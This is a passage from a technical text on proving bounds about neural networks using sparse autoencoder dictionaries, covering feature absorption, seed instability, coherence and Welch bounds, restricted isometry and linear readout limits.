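Now suppose that the network classifies whether a token names a fruit. It uses a neuron with output $\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_1,a\rangle-0.5)$, where $a$ is the activation vector, and answers yes if the output is positive. This is correct for every token. A proof that uses the dictionary with absorption might have only two cases, fruit latent on and fruit latent off. In the first case the neuron's output is 0.5, which proves the answer correct for 20% of the tokens. The second case contains both apples and tokens with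 no fruit, so the output can be 0.5 or 0. A single bound for the whole case cannot show that the network answers yes for the apples and no for the rest. The proof therefore cannot verify any answers in this case, and it establishes an accuracy of only 20%.

Taking "fruit latent off" to mean "no fruit" would be a worse mistake, because it would imply that the neuron is off throughout the second case. That is false for apples, and the theorem would no longer follow.

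We can fix this by defining the case with a *union* of latents. "Fruit present" becomes "the fruit latent or the apple latent is on", which covers 25% of the tokens, and the neuron outputs 0.5 on all of them. In the other case, both latents are off and the neuron outputs 0. The proof still has two cases, but it now establishes an accuracy of 100%.

Using full active sets as cases also avoids the problem, because the apple latent alone decodes to $w_1+w_2$. Both dictionaries have three active sets here, and absorption lowers the maximum number of active latents from two to one. Absorption is therefore harmless to a proof that computes everything from the decoder directions, but it causes problems when the proof relies on a latent's label or merges all the active sets in which a particular latent is off.

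In a real dictionary, many latents may have absorbed the same property. Let $p$ be the property's direction, with length 1. Latent $i$ can add at most $u_i\,|\langle p, w_i\rangle|$ to the activation along $p$, where $u_i$ is the latent's upper limit and $w_i$ is now its decoder direction. The union should include every latent with a large bound. When the whole union is off, it is safe to conclude that the property is absent only if the remaining latents are also too weak together. This can be checked by adding the $k$ largest of their bounds, where $k$ is the maximum number of active latents, and then adding the residual limit $\varepsilon$. The calculation takes one inner product per latent.

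### How often absorption happens

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption on a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) on the activations of Gemma 2 2B and compared it with the latents of Gemma Scope dictionaries. In one dictionary for layer 3, a latent fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a latent specific to "short" fires instead.

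The "short" latent's direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for the right letter. After the researchers removed the S direction from the latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. A union based on cosines alone could easily miss such a latent, which is why the test above multiplies by $u_i$.

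To measure the rate, they took the words that the probe classified correctly and counted those on which every latent for the letter was inactive and one other latent acted in their place. That latent had to align somewhat with the probe and affect the model's answer much more than any other latent did. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Shi and colleagues report average rates of up to about 0.35, rising with both the size of the dictionary and its sparsity. At that rate, inferring from an inactive latent that the property is absent would be wrong for about a third of the words that have the property.

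The measure leaves out words on which several latents share the absorption or the main latent still fires weakly, so Chanin and colleagues think it underestimates absorption. But they set its thresholds by hand, and Shi and colleagues note that there is no estimate of its false positives. The measure covers only spelling. It stops at layer 17 because in later layers the information about the letter has already moved to another position.

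### Different sizes and seeds give different latents

Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). If SAE latents were canonical, there would be one right list of cases. To test completeness, they moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed something. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents has a latent for "make sure", but the smallest SAE, with 768, has no counterpart. Other latents covered the same information as similar latents in the smaller SAE, so adding them made the reconstruction worse until the researchers removed the similar ones.

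"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. The second SAE had 2,304 latents, with an average of four active for each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. The parts explained 55.47% of the variance of the directions. For directions of length 1, that leaves a typical error of up to 0.67, so a proof could not replace latents with their parts without a very large residual.

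A proof does not need atomic latents, though. Leask and colleagues illustrate composition with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary has six latents and represents a blue square with two of them, while a larger one has nine latents, one for each combination. Nine active sets occur in either dictionary, but the binomial formula gives 15 for the small one because it includes impossible pairs such as red and blue. For the larger one it gives nine. Composed latents can therefore give a more accurate count of active sets, as long as few attributes combine. With ten attributes of three values each, a dictionary of all combinations would need 59,049 latents instead of 30.

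The latents an SAE learns also depend on the random seed that sets its starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs with 131K latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. A post by EleutherAI, their research group, reports an overlap of about 53% between two TopK SAEs and greater overlap between narrower SAEs.

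Smaller dictionaries were also more consistent across seeds in other measurements. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of the latents in a 3,072-latent SAE had a close match under another seed, though they allowed several latents to share a match. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, required one-to-one matches between dictionaries for a Google embedding model, and the overlap fell from 91.8% with 512 latents to 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768.

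Stability across seeds also depends on training length and sparsity. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that it rises along an S-shaped curve with more training data when 64 or 128 latents are active, but stays near zero when 256 are. Six statistics from a single training run predict which latents will recur across seeds, ranking a stable latent above an unstable one about 87% of the time.

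None of this makes a bound invalid, and one can train several dictionaries and keep the one that gives the best bound. But the list of cases from one seed is a poor guide to the cases from another, and the number of cases may also differ.

The unstable latents may matter less than one would expect from their number. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable latents carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next token, while unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. Together the unstable latents occupy a low-dimensional subspace that recurs across seeds, although each SAE divides it differently. A proof could describe this subspace by coordinates with known ranges, as with the subspace of the dense latents, instead of using cases for the arbitrary divisions.

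### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that there is a right dictionary after all, and that differences between SAEs are compatible with it. They assume that a model's representation of an input $x$ is exactly

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i ,$$

where the $a_i$ are $M$ fixed directions of length 1, called *atoms*, and the strengths $z_i(x)$ are never negative. At most $K$ of them are nonzero on any input. The directions must also be distinct enough that no combination of up to $2K$ of them nearly cancels. Finally, the inputs must be *rich*: for every set of $K$ atoms, there must be inputs that use only those atoms, with strengths so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional spaces contains them all.

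Under these assumptions, every exact dictionary of this kind activates at least $K$ latents on some input, and one with fewer than $M$ latents activates at least $2K$ on some input. A dictionary with exactly $M$ latents that never activates more than $K$ at once must be the atomic one, apart from the order of the latents. The theorem does not exclude larger dictionaries, which could add composed latents to the atoms.

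The proof of the $2K$ bound starts from a rival dictionary that never uses more than $2K-1$ latents on any input. Because the inputs are rich and there are finitely many sets of latents, for any $K$ atoms a single such set must be able to reproduce everything those atoms can. The proof links each atom to the latents that reconstruct it. Any $K$ atoms have links to at most $2K-1$ latents. Any group of up to $2K$ atoms has links to at least as many latents as it has atoms, since its atoms are linearly independent. Peng and colleagues prove from these two facts that groups of every size have links to at least as many latents as atoms. By Hall's marriage theorem, each atom can then be assigned its own latent, so the rival has at least $M$ latents. They have also checked their theoretical results in the proof assistant Lean.

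A smaller dictionary therefore doesn't reduce the number of possible cases. Take $M=16{,}384$ atoms and $K=50$.

| Exact dictionary | Latents | Maximum active | Possible active sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 16,384 | 50 | $2^{486}$ |
| Half the size | 8,192 | at least 100 | at least $2^{774}$ |
| Three quarters of the size, in 768 dimensions | 12,288 | at least 193 | at least $2^{1428}$ |

Halving the dictionary multiplies the count by at least $2^{288}$, because the longer descriptions outweigh the shorter list of latents. The second row is also optimistic. Another theorem in the same paper shows that, for almost every choice of directions in $d$ dimensions, an exact dictionary with $M'$ latents must use at least

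$$1+(d-1)\,\frac{M-M'}{M}$$

of them on some input, and that $M'$ must be larger than $M/2$. So for almost every choice of directions a dictionary of half the size does not exist. The same formula gives the 193 in the last row.

A proof might not need all of those sets. By the first step of the argument above, one set of latents can reproduce everything that a given set of atoms can, so $2^{486}$ well-chosen sets would be enough if the intervals allow negative strengths. But the prover would have to find those sets, and each would have about twice as many coordinates or more. The theorem also doesn't cover dictionaries that leave a residual, as every SAE does.

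### Tests on two embedding models

Trained dictionaries are not exact and are probably too small to hold every atom, so Peng and colleagues prove a second result, the *recovery principle*. A dictionary that is too small but has the right sparsity, and comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error, must still contain the most common atoms. The guarantee is weak, because if the $i$-th most common atom occurs in proportion to $1/i^2$, the number of atoms guaranteed grows only as the square root of the dictionary size. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the result guarantees.

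The principle predicts that common latents should persist as dictionaries grow. To test this, the researchers trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million texts, using two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. The SAEs had 512 to 131,072 latents, with 32 to 128 active. A latent counted as persistent if it had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. Of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs, 72.6% persisted through all five larger sizes for one model and 69.4% for the other. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, a standard method without sparsity, the overlap was mostly 0% and at most 15%.

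The theory also predicts that some general latents will vanish and then return as the dictionary grows. With 512 latents, one latent fired on most words that start with "a", including 96% of those that start with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the best match fired on only 24% of the "ab" words, because separate latents covered "ab", "ap" and "as". With 131,072 latents, a general latent again fired on 95% of them, alongside latents for the specific prefixes. Peng and colleagues attribute the middle stage to a shortage of latents. If a family with one general and two specific features gets only two latents, the best use of each latent is to represent the general feature together with one of the specific features. The effect disappeared when they allowed more active latents in the smaller SAEs, so overly strict sparsity may be the main cause of splitting.

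This could reconcile their findings with those of Leask and colleagues, whose SAEs used about 44 active latents at dictionary sizes of both 12,288 and 98,304, but it does not settle the matter for text-generating models. An embedding model's final vector summarises a text, while a proof about a language model has to describe the activations at each layer and position. Peng and colleagues did not test those activations and name them as a natural next step. The strict hierarchies that cause absorption also violate the richness assumption, because an apple never occurs without a fruit. A separate theorem covers simple hierarchies, but it guarantees only that some latent fires on nearly the right inputs, not that the latent's direction matches the atom's.

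Matched latents also differ too much to make dictionaries interchangeable in a proof. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.7 are 0.77 apart, so replacing a latent of strength 10 with its match could move the decoded activation by 7.7.

### Hierarchical dictionaries and the choice of sparsity

Several kinds of SAE are designed to prevent absorption. A *Matryoshka SAE* trains nested dictionaries. A small first group of latents has to reconstruct the activations by itself, and so does each larger group, which includes the smaller ones. If a fruit latent in the first group did not activate on apples, that group's reconstruction error would rise.

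Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, impose the hierarchy directly. Each latent below the top level has a parent, and its value becomes zero whenever the parent is off. A proof can use this rule without trusting the encoder, since the checker can reject any list of values in which a latent is on and its parent is off. The rule also reduces the number of possible sets of active latents. If 16,384 latents formed 1,024 families, each with a parent and 15 children, the number of possible sets of 50 active latents would fall from $2^{486}$ to about $2^{314}$. Even when a parent and all its children are off, the parent's property may still be present, because a latent outside the family may have absorbed it.

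In tests on GPT-2 small, tree and Matryoshka SAEs both had less splitting and absorption than a TopK SAE, and the tree SAE also reconstructed the activations better than the other two. Its main drawback was that many of its latents never fired. The matching-pursuit SAE from *From Flat to Hierarchical* had the best reconstruction of all but did worse than TopK on both splitting and absorption, so a small residual doesn't show that the latents fit their labels. Cao and colleagues also show that a child can be unrelated to its parent in meaning. For example, one latent for times of day had a child that fired on words such as "Republican". This doesn't affect the count, but it makes the cases' names misleading.

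According to Shi and colleagues, dictionaries with too few active latents mix correlated features together, while those with too many settle on other, meaningless mixtures. They cite work that found many common dictionaries too sparse. But allowing more active latents increases the number of possible sets of active latents. With 4,096 latents, going from 32 to 128 active raises that number from $2^{266}$ to $2^{817}$. The latents' directions can also overlap less, which reduces interference and partly compensates for the larger number of sets. Among Peng and colleagues' latents for prefixes starting with "a", the median cosine between directions fell from 0.144 in a dictionary with 32,768 latents and 64 active to 0.008 in one with 131,072 latents and 128 active.

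### Repeating the count

Since no theory yet identifies the right dictionary for a language model, anyone who reports a number of cases should check how much it depends on the dictionary. One can do this with the measurements already described for a single dictionary:

1. Fix the tokens and the residual limit $\varepsilon$. Train dictionaries of at least three sizes, with at least three seeds each, and adjust the sparsity until the same share of tokens stays within $\varepsilon$. Otherwise a dictionary can get a low count just by leaving more in the residual.
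2. For each dictionary, count the distinct active sets, pairs and triples, and estimate the share of new tokens whose set is missing from the list.
3. Match the latents between seeds. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a standard way to do this, which computes the cosine between every two decoder directions, finds the best one-to-one pairing and uses 0.7 as the threshold. It ignores the sign of the cosine. For a proof the sign should count, since latents with opposite directions push the activations opposite ways.
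4. Merge latents that seem to be splits of one another into unions, count again, and compute the bound for the merged cases.

If the counts differ greatly between dictionaries of the same size trained with different seeds, they depend more on the training run than on the network. If a larger dictionary has many more cases but merging brings the number back down without loosening the bound, the extra latents were splits that were unnecessary for the proof. If merging does loosen the bound, the network treats the finer cases differently, and the larger dictionary may be worth the extra checking. The final choice should rest on the proved bound and the number of operations needed to check it, because having fewer cases doesn't help if each has a vacuous bound.

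## Bounding interference for every sparse combination at once

A theorem about every combination of at most 20 latents from a dictionary of 1,536 covers about $2^{150}$ active sets, but proving it doesn't necessarily require $2^{150}$ checks. If the quantity to bound is a weighted sum of the latents' strengths, one can find the worst active set by sorting 1,536 numbers, because each latent's term in the sum doesn't depend on the other latents.

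### Finding the worst active set by sorting

Suppose a readout takes the inner product of the activations with a fixed vector $v$, such as a feature's own direction or a neuron's weights. One unit of latent $i$ adds $c_i = \langle v, w_i\rangle$ to the result. Suppose also that every strength $f_i$ lies between 0 and 1, at most $k$ of them are nonzero, and there is no residual. The result is largest when the $k$ latents with the largest positive $c_i$ are at full strength, since swapping any of them for another latent can't increase the sum. It is smallest when the $k$ latents with the most negative $c_i$ are at full strength. If latent $i$ has an upper limit $u_i$ other than 1, we sort by $u_i c_i$ instead. A residual of length up to $\varepsilon$ widens the range by $\varepsilon\|v\|$ on each side.

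For example, let $v$ be the direction of one feature, and suppose its inner products with the directions of seven other features are

$$0.30,\quad 0.22,\quad 0.15,\quad 0.05,\quad -0.04,\quad -0.18,\quad -0.25.$$

At most three features are active at a time. If the feature is absent, there are 64 possible combinations of the others. The three smallest numbers add up to $-0.47$ and the three largest to $0.67$, so the readout always lies between those values. If the feature is present at full strength, at most two others can be active, so the readout is at least $1 - 0.25 - 0.18 = 0.57$. The two ranges overlap, so no threshold can separate the two cases every time. If at most two features could be active, the readout would be at most 0.52 without the feature and at least 0.75 with it, and a threshold of 0.6 would always work.

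The same method gives the range of a ReLU neuron. Suppose seven latents change a neuron's sum by $0.9$, $0.5$, $0.4$, $0.1$, $-0.2$, $-0.3$ and $-0.6$, and the neuron's constant is $-0.5$. With at most three latents active, the sum ranges from $-1.6$ to $1.3$. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the output ranges from 0 to exactly 1.3. If the constant were $-2$, the sum would be at most $-0.2$, and the neuron would be off for every sparse combination. The earlier test for undecided neurons had to run again for each feature case, but this one can determine whether a neuron is on or off for all of them at once.

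*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) applies this argument to image classifiers when an attacker may change up to $t$ pixels. In a small example from the paper, a network has three inputs, of which at most two may change. Letting all three change proves only that the output is at least $-1$, while the sorted bounds prove that it is at least 0.05 and therefore positive.

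They also prove a theorem about the *convex hull* of all the sparse combinations, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For strengths between 0 and 1, the hull consists of all the strengths that satisfy

$$0 \le f_i \le 1 \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^m f_i \le k .$$

With 1,536 latents, this replaces $2^{150}$ active sets with 3,073 inequalities. The hull also contains vectors that aren't sparse, such as the one in which every latent has strength $20/1536$. These vectors don't loosen the bound on a linear readout, because its extreme values over the hull occur at sparse combinations, but they can loosen the bound on a nonlinear function.

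We can tighten the sorted bound if we know which latents can occur together. For instance, if at most one of the day-of-the-week latents can be on at a time, we keep only the largest of their contributions before sorting.

### Different neurons have different worst sets

The sorted range is exact for one readout, but a proof usually needs many readouts together. Suppose that neuron $A$ adds up latents 1 and 2, neuron $B$ adds up latents 3 and 4, and at most two latents can be on. Each neuron can reach 2. Adding these limits gives a bound of 4 on the total the next layer receives, but reaching 4 would require four active latents, so the true maximum is 2. With ten such neurons, each reading a separate pair of latents, the bound would be ten times too large. The mean+diff trick reduced this same loss in the proof about the largest of four numbers.

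If both neurons are on throughout, we can avoid the loss by adding their weights first and sorting once. Here the combined readout gives each of the four latents an effect of 1, so the two largest add up to 2. More generally, we can use a linear program over the hull, which requires the same latent strengths for every neuron. Neither method is exact when some ReLUs could be either on or off, and the proof needs a separate bound for the nonlinearity in that case.

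The loss can be severe. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested their bounds on eight image classifiers, using the first 100 test images for each and letting a single pixel change. For one network, the sorted bounds proved the safety of 94 of the 97 images that an exact verifier had shown to be safe. For four other networks, they proved the safety of none of the 313 safe images. These networks have several layers, so loose bounds on the ReLUs also contributed.

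A program called CoVerD divides the problem by choosing groups of up to 200 pixels so that every possible set of $t$ pixels fits inside at least one group. It then verifies each group as a whole. Using the sorted bounds inside the groups made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks. Grouping is impractical for large active sets. A group of 200 latents contains about $2^{90}$ sets of 20, so covering all $2^{150}$ such sets would take at least $2^{60}$ groups.

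### Coherence and cumulative coherence

When the readout for each feature uses the feature's own direction, one number can bound the interference for the entire dictionary. The *coherence* is the largest overlap between two different directions of length 1:

$$\mu = \max_{i\neq j} |\langle w_i, w_j\rangle| .$$

When feature strengths lie between $-1$ and 1, each active feature changes another feature's readout by at most $\mu$. The error is therefore at most $k\mu$ for an inactive feature and $(k-1)\mu$ for an active one, which is itself one of the $k$. The residual again adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the error.

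Multiplying the largest overlap by $k$ gives a much looser bound than sorting. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen compared the two methods for changed pixels. When more than four pixels could change, multiplying the largest contribution by the number of changed pixels proved fewer cases than ignoring sparsity.

A sharper measure is the *cumulative coherence*, also called the Babel function. *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning* (2010) argues that it is better suited than plain coherence to measuring the effect of overlap on sparse combinations. It is the largest total overlap between one direction and $r$ others:

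$$\mu_1(r) = \max_i \ \max_{\substack{|T|=r\\ i\notin T}} \ \sum_{j\in T} |\langle w_i, w_j\rangle| .$$

The error is at most $\mu_1(k)$ for an inactive feature and $\mu_1(k-1)$ for an active one, and $\mu_1(r)$ never exceeds $r\mu$. To compute $\mu_1(r)$, we sort each feature's absolute overlaps with the other features, add the $r$ largest, and take the largest total across all features. For the crosscoder, this takes 1.18 million inner products, or about 900 million multiplications.

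Suppose a dictionary consists of 768 perpendicular directions and their 768 opposites. Its coherence is 1, so for $k=20$ the plain bound is 20. The cumulative coherence is only 1, because each direction overlaps with one other. A separate sorted bound for each feature is better still, because a strongly overlapping pair affects only the bounds for those two features.

This matters for trained dictionaries, in which most overlaps are small but a few are very large. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that the overlaps in standard SAEs peak sharply at zero. However, Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, report that the coherence of pretrained SAEs often exceeds even a loose theoretical limit of $\sqrt{20\ln m/d}$, which is about 0.5 for 12,288 latents in 768 dimensions. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025),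 in *DB-KSVD*, trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B by a classical method instead of an SAE, and many of the directions were almost parallel to another one. Plain coherence is then close to 1, so a bound based on it guarantees almost nothing about any feature, even if the others are well separated. Nesting the dictionary, as Matryoshka SAEs do, lowered the overlaps considerably.

The overlaps in the whole dictionary can also differ from those among latents that are active together. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several SAEs on images of handwritten digits. One of them chooses latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left unexplained. Its dictionary had the highest cumulative coherence, but the latents it chose for any one image overlapped less than those of the other SAEs. A theorem about the active sets in a dataset can use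 these smaller overlaps, but a theorem about all sparse combinations has to allow for the latents that overlap more being active together.

### The Welch bound and typical interference

No choice of directions can make the coherence arbitrarily small when there are more features than dimensions. The *Welch bound* states the limit:

$$\mu \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d\,(m-1)}} .$$

The derivation uses the $m\times m$ table $G$ of all the inner products $\langle w_i, w_j\rangle$. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $m$. At most $d$ of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in $d$ dimensions. If $d$ numbers add up to $m$, their squares add up to at least $m^2/d$, and the squared eigenvalues have the same total as the squared entries of $G$. The diagonal accounts for $m$ of this total, so the off-diagonal squares add up to at least $m^2/d - m = m(m-d)/d$. There are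 $m(m-1)$ of them, so their average is at least $\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}$. The largest overlap is at least the square root of that average.

For the crosscoder's 1,536 latents in 768 dimensions, $\mu$ is at least 0.0255. With 20 active latents, the smallest error the coherence bound could guarantee is therefore 0.48 for an active feature and 0.51 for an inactive one. For strengths between 0 and 1, a readout that always returned 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5. For 16,384 latents in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, $\mu$ is at least 0.0193. With 100 active latents, the smallest error the bound could guarantee is 1.91, which is vacuous for strengths in that range.

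These figures assume that every pair of directions overlaps by exactly the minimum, which may be impossible for a given $m$ and $d$. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) shows that very large dictionaries exist with overlaps within a constant factor of $1/\sqrt{d}$. When $m$ is much larger than $d$, the Welch bound is close to $1/\sqrt{d}$. Randomly chosen directions have a larger maximum overlap, of order $\sqrt{\log d/d}$.

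Typical interference is much smaller than the worst case. If every overlap has magnitude $\mu$ and a random sign, the contributions of $k$ active features partly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of $\mu\sqrt{k}$, while the worst case is $k\mu$.

| | 1,536 latents, 20 active | 16,384 latents, 100 active |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 768 | 2,304 |
| Lowest possible coherence | 0.0255 | 0.0193 |
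| Worst error, active feature | 0.48 | 1.91 |
| Worst error, inactive feature | 0.51 | 1.93 |
| Typical error with random signs | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The probability that all 20 contributions have the same sign is about one in 500,000. But the worst case can occur, because a feature in this dictionary has 1,535 overlaps and at least 768 of them must have the same sign. Someone who could choose the active set freely would have many ways to produce the full error.

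The gap is also large for random directions. In 768 dimensions, their overlaps have a standard deviation of 0.036. The 20 largest of a feature's 1,535 overlaps would add up to about 1.9, compared with a typical interference of 0.16. Sorting therefore makes the bound exact for each feature, but the bound is still large. Interference in real text may also be higher than the typical figure, because features that occur together may have related directions whose overlaps don't cancel.

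### When the activations determine the active set

The example with three directions at 120° showed that the activations can determine the strengths even when a simple readout gets them wrong. We then need to know whether two different sparse combinations can produce the same activations.

They can't if

$$k < \tfrac12\Big(1+\frac1\mu\Big).$$

To see why, suppose that two different combinations of at most $k$ latents decode to the same vector. Subtracting one from the other gives coefficients $n_i$, at most $2k$ of them nonzero, with $\sum_i n_i w_i = 0$. Let $n_1$ be the largest in absolute value. Taking the inner product with $w_1$ shows that $n_1$ must cancel the interference from at most $2k-1$ other latents, each contributing at most $\mu|n_1|$. So $(2k-1)\mu$ must be at least 1, which contradicts the condition.

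At its lowest possible coherence, the crosscoder's dictionary satisfies the condition for $k$ below 20.09, so 20 active latents pass and 21 fail. The crosscoder's mean is 20 active latents, so any input with more than the mean fails the condition. For 16,384 latents in 2,304 dimensions, the limit at the lowest possible coherence is 26.4, so 100 active latents are far too many. If the true coherence is 0.5, the condition guarantees uniqueness only for a single active latent. Valentin and colleagues note that the best possible limit grows only as the square root of the number of dimensions.

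Under the same condition, standard algorithms such as orthogonal matching pursuit can find the right combination. A single encoding step needs a stronger condition. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) proves that choosing the latents with the largest inner products finds the true active set if the dictionary is incoherent enough. The coherence argument guarantees this only if the weakest active feature is more than $(2k-1)\mu$ times as strong as the strongest. In the crosscoder's best case, $(2k-1)\mu$ is 0.995, so all 20 features would have to be almost equally strong.

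A weaker requirement than small coherence is the *restricted isometry property*. Let $W$ be the matrix whose columns are the directions $w_i$. It has the property for sparsity $K$ and tolerance $\delta$ if

$$(1-\delta)\,\|f\|^2 \;\le\; \|Wf\|^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\|f\|^2$$

for every $f$ with at most $K$ nonzero entries. Decoding then roughly preserves the length of every sparse vector. Overlaps may be larger than coherence would allow, provided that no sparse combination nearly cancels.

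If this holds for $K = 2k$ with $\delta$ below 1, every combination of $k$ latents decodes to a different vector, since the difference of two combinations has at most $2k$ nonzero entries and can't decode to zero. The guarantee survives a residual. If two combinations $f$ and $f'$ both decode to within $\varepsilon$ of the same activations, then

$$\|f-f'\| \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1-\delta}} .$$

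With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the right side is 0.28, so any latent stronger than that in one combination must also be active in the other. This would help a proof whose checker might otherwise accept the same activations under several very different active sets. Peng and colleagues require that no combination of up to $2K$ of their atoms nearly cancels, which is the lower bound in the same property.

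### Why restricted isometry is hard to check

Random matrices have the restricted isometry property with high probability, and in far fewer dimensions than coherence would suggest. A trained dictionary isn't random, so a proof would have to verify the property for that particular matrix. The property must hold for every set of $K$ columns, and sorting doesn't help because the length of $Wf$ depends on all the pairs of active latents together.

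Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues (2012) proved in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* that testing a matrix for restricted isometry is NP-hard in general. They start from the known NP-hard problem of deciding whether a matrix of whole numbers has $K$ linearly dependent columns. They scale the matrix down so that the upper half of the property always holds. If $K$ columns are dependent, some sparse vector decodes to zero and the lower half fails for every $\delta$ below 1. If no $K$ columns are dependent, a certain determinant is a positive whole number for every set of $K$ columns, so it is at least 1. This keeps the lengths of decoded vectors above a tiny but known limit, so the matrix has the property when $\delta$ is chosen extremely close to 1. A fast test for restricted isometry would therefore also solve the problem about dependent columns.

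That argument leaves open whether moderate values of $\delta$ are easier to test. *Computational Complexity of Certifying Restricted Isometry Property* (2014) shows that even approximate certification is hard if the small-set expansion hypothesis, an unproved conjecture, is true.

The compactness of a proof depends only on the work of checking it, so a certificate can take a long time to find as long as it can be checked quickly. Such certificates can't exist for every matrix that has the property unless NP equals co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. One bad set of columns is enough to show that the property *fails*, but no comparably short evidence is known that all the sets are good.

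Certifying the property is hard for the worst matrices, but Bandeira and colleagues note that coherence can still certify it when $K$ is small. For any $K$ columns of length 1, Gershgorin's circle theorem puts all the eigenvalues of their table of inner products within $(K-1)\mu$ of 1, so the property holds with $\delta = (K-1)\mu$. For pairs of 20-latent combinations at the crosscoder's lowest possible coherence, this bound gives $\delta = 39 \times 0.0255 = 0.995$, just below the limit of 1. For pairs of 100-latent combinations in the larger dictionary, the bound gives 3.84, which proves nothing. That dictionary might still have the property, but a proof would need some other special structure in the matrix.

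### How many dimensions linear readout needs

The coherence bound might be weak only because it uses each feature's own direction as the readout. Garg and colleagues settle how much better any linear readout can do as the dictionary grows. They write the features into $d$ dimensions with vectors $a_1,\dots,a_m$ and read them back with possibly different vectors $b_1,\dots,b_m$. They then ask how large $d$ must be for every readout to have an error below $\varepsilon$ on every combination of at most $k$ features, with strengths between $-1$ and 1. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, a width of order

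$$k^2\log m$$

is enough, and a width of order at least

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac mk$$

is necessary. With nonlinear decoding, a classical result in compressed sensing shows that a width of order $k\log(m/k)$ is enough. One such decoder is *basis pursuit*, which finds the strengths with the smallest total absolute value that reproduce the activations.

The proof that $k^2 \log m$ is enough uses random vectors. Each coordinate of $a_i$ is $1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$, chosen independently and with equal probability, and $b_i = a_i$. The inner product of two different vectors is then an average of $d$ random signs, so the probability that it exceeds $\mu$ in absolute value is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. There are fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs, so if $d$ is larger than $4\ln m/\mu^2$, there is a positive probability that no inner product exceeds $\mu$ in absolute value, which means such a set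 of vectors exists. Setting $\mu = \varepsilon/k$ keeps the total interference below $\varepsilon$.

With 1,536 features, 20 of them active, and an error below 0.5, this construction needs about 47,000 dimensions. Doubling the number of features adds only about 4,400 dimensions, while doubling the number of active features quadruples the requirement. A layer can therefore store exponentially many features, as long as very few are active at once.

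The lower bound must hold for every choice of reading and writing vectors. The numbers $\langle b_i, a_j\rangle$ form a matrix of rank at most $d$, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1 because each readout has to respond to its own feature. Noga Alon proved that a low-rank matrix with ones on the diagonal must have a large entry elsewhere. If $d$ is too small, some feature therefore interferes with another feature's readout by more than $\varepsilon/k$.

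A contradiction requires an error above $\varepsilon$, and one such pair isn't enough to produce it. So Garg and colleagues apply Alon's theorem to every group of $m/(4k+1)$ features and find an interfering pair in each. They then draw a graph whose points are the features and whose lines join the interfering pairs. Every group of that size contains a line, so Turán's theorem implies that the graph has many lines. Some readout therefore receives interference above $\varepsilon/k$ from each of at least $2k$ features. For at least $k$ of these, the interference has the same sign, and switching on those $k$ produces an error above $\varepsilon$.

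The lower bound describes growth and doesn't apply directly to the two example dictionaries. It holds only when $\varepsilon$ is larger than $k^{3/2}\sqrt{5/m}$, which is 5.1 for the crosscoder and 17.5 for the larger dictionary, both much larger than any useful error.

A variation on the Welch argument does give a result at these sizes. Suppose that each readout responds to its own feature with exactly 1. The off-diagonal squares in the table then still add up to at least $m(m-d)/d$, whatever the reading vectors are. For 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions, some readout must have squared interferences that add up to at least 6.1. Let $s$ be the total size of its 100 largest interferences. None of the remaining 16,283 can exceed $s/100$, so

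$$6.1 \;\le\; s^2 + 16{,}283\Big(\frac{s}{100}\Big)^2 ,$$

which makes $s$ at least 1.5. With strengths between 0 and 1, at least half of this total can push the readout in one direction, for an error of about 0.76. Choosing better reading vectors therefore can't rescue a guarantee for all sets of 100 active features in this layer.

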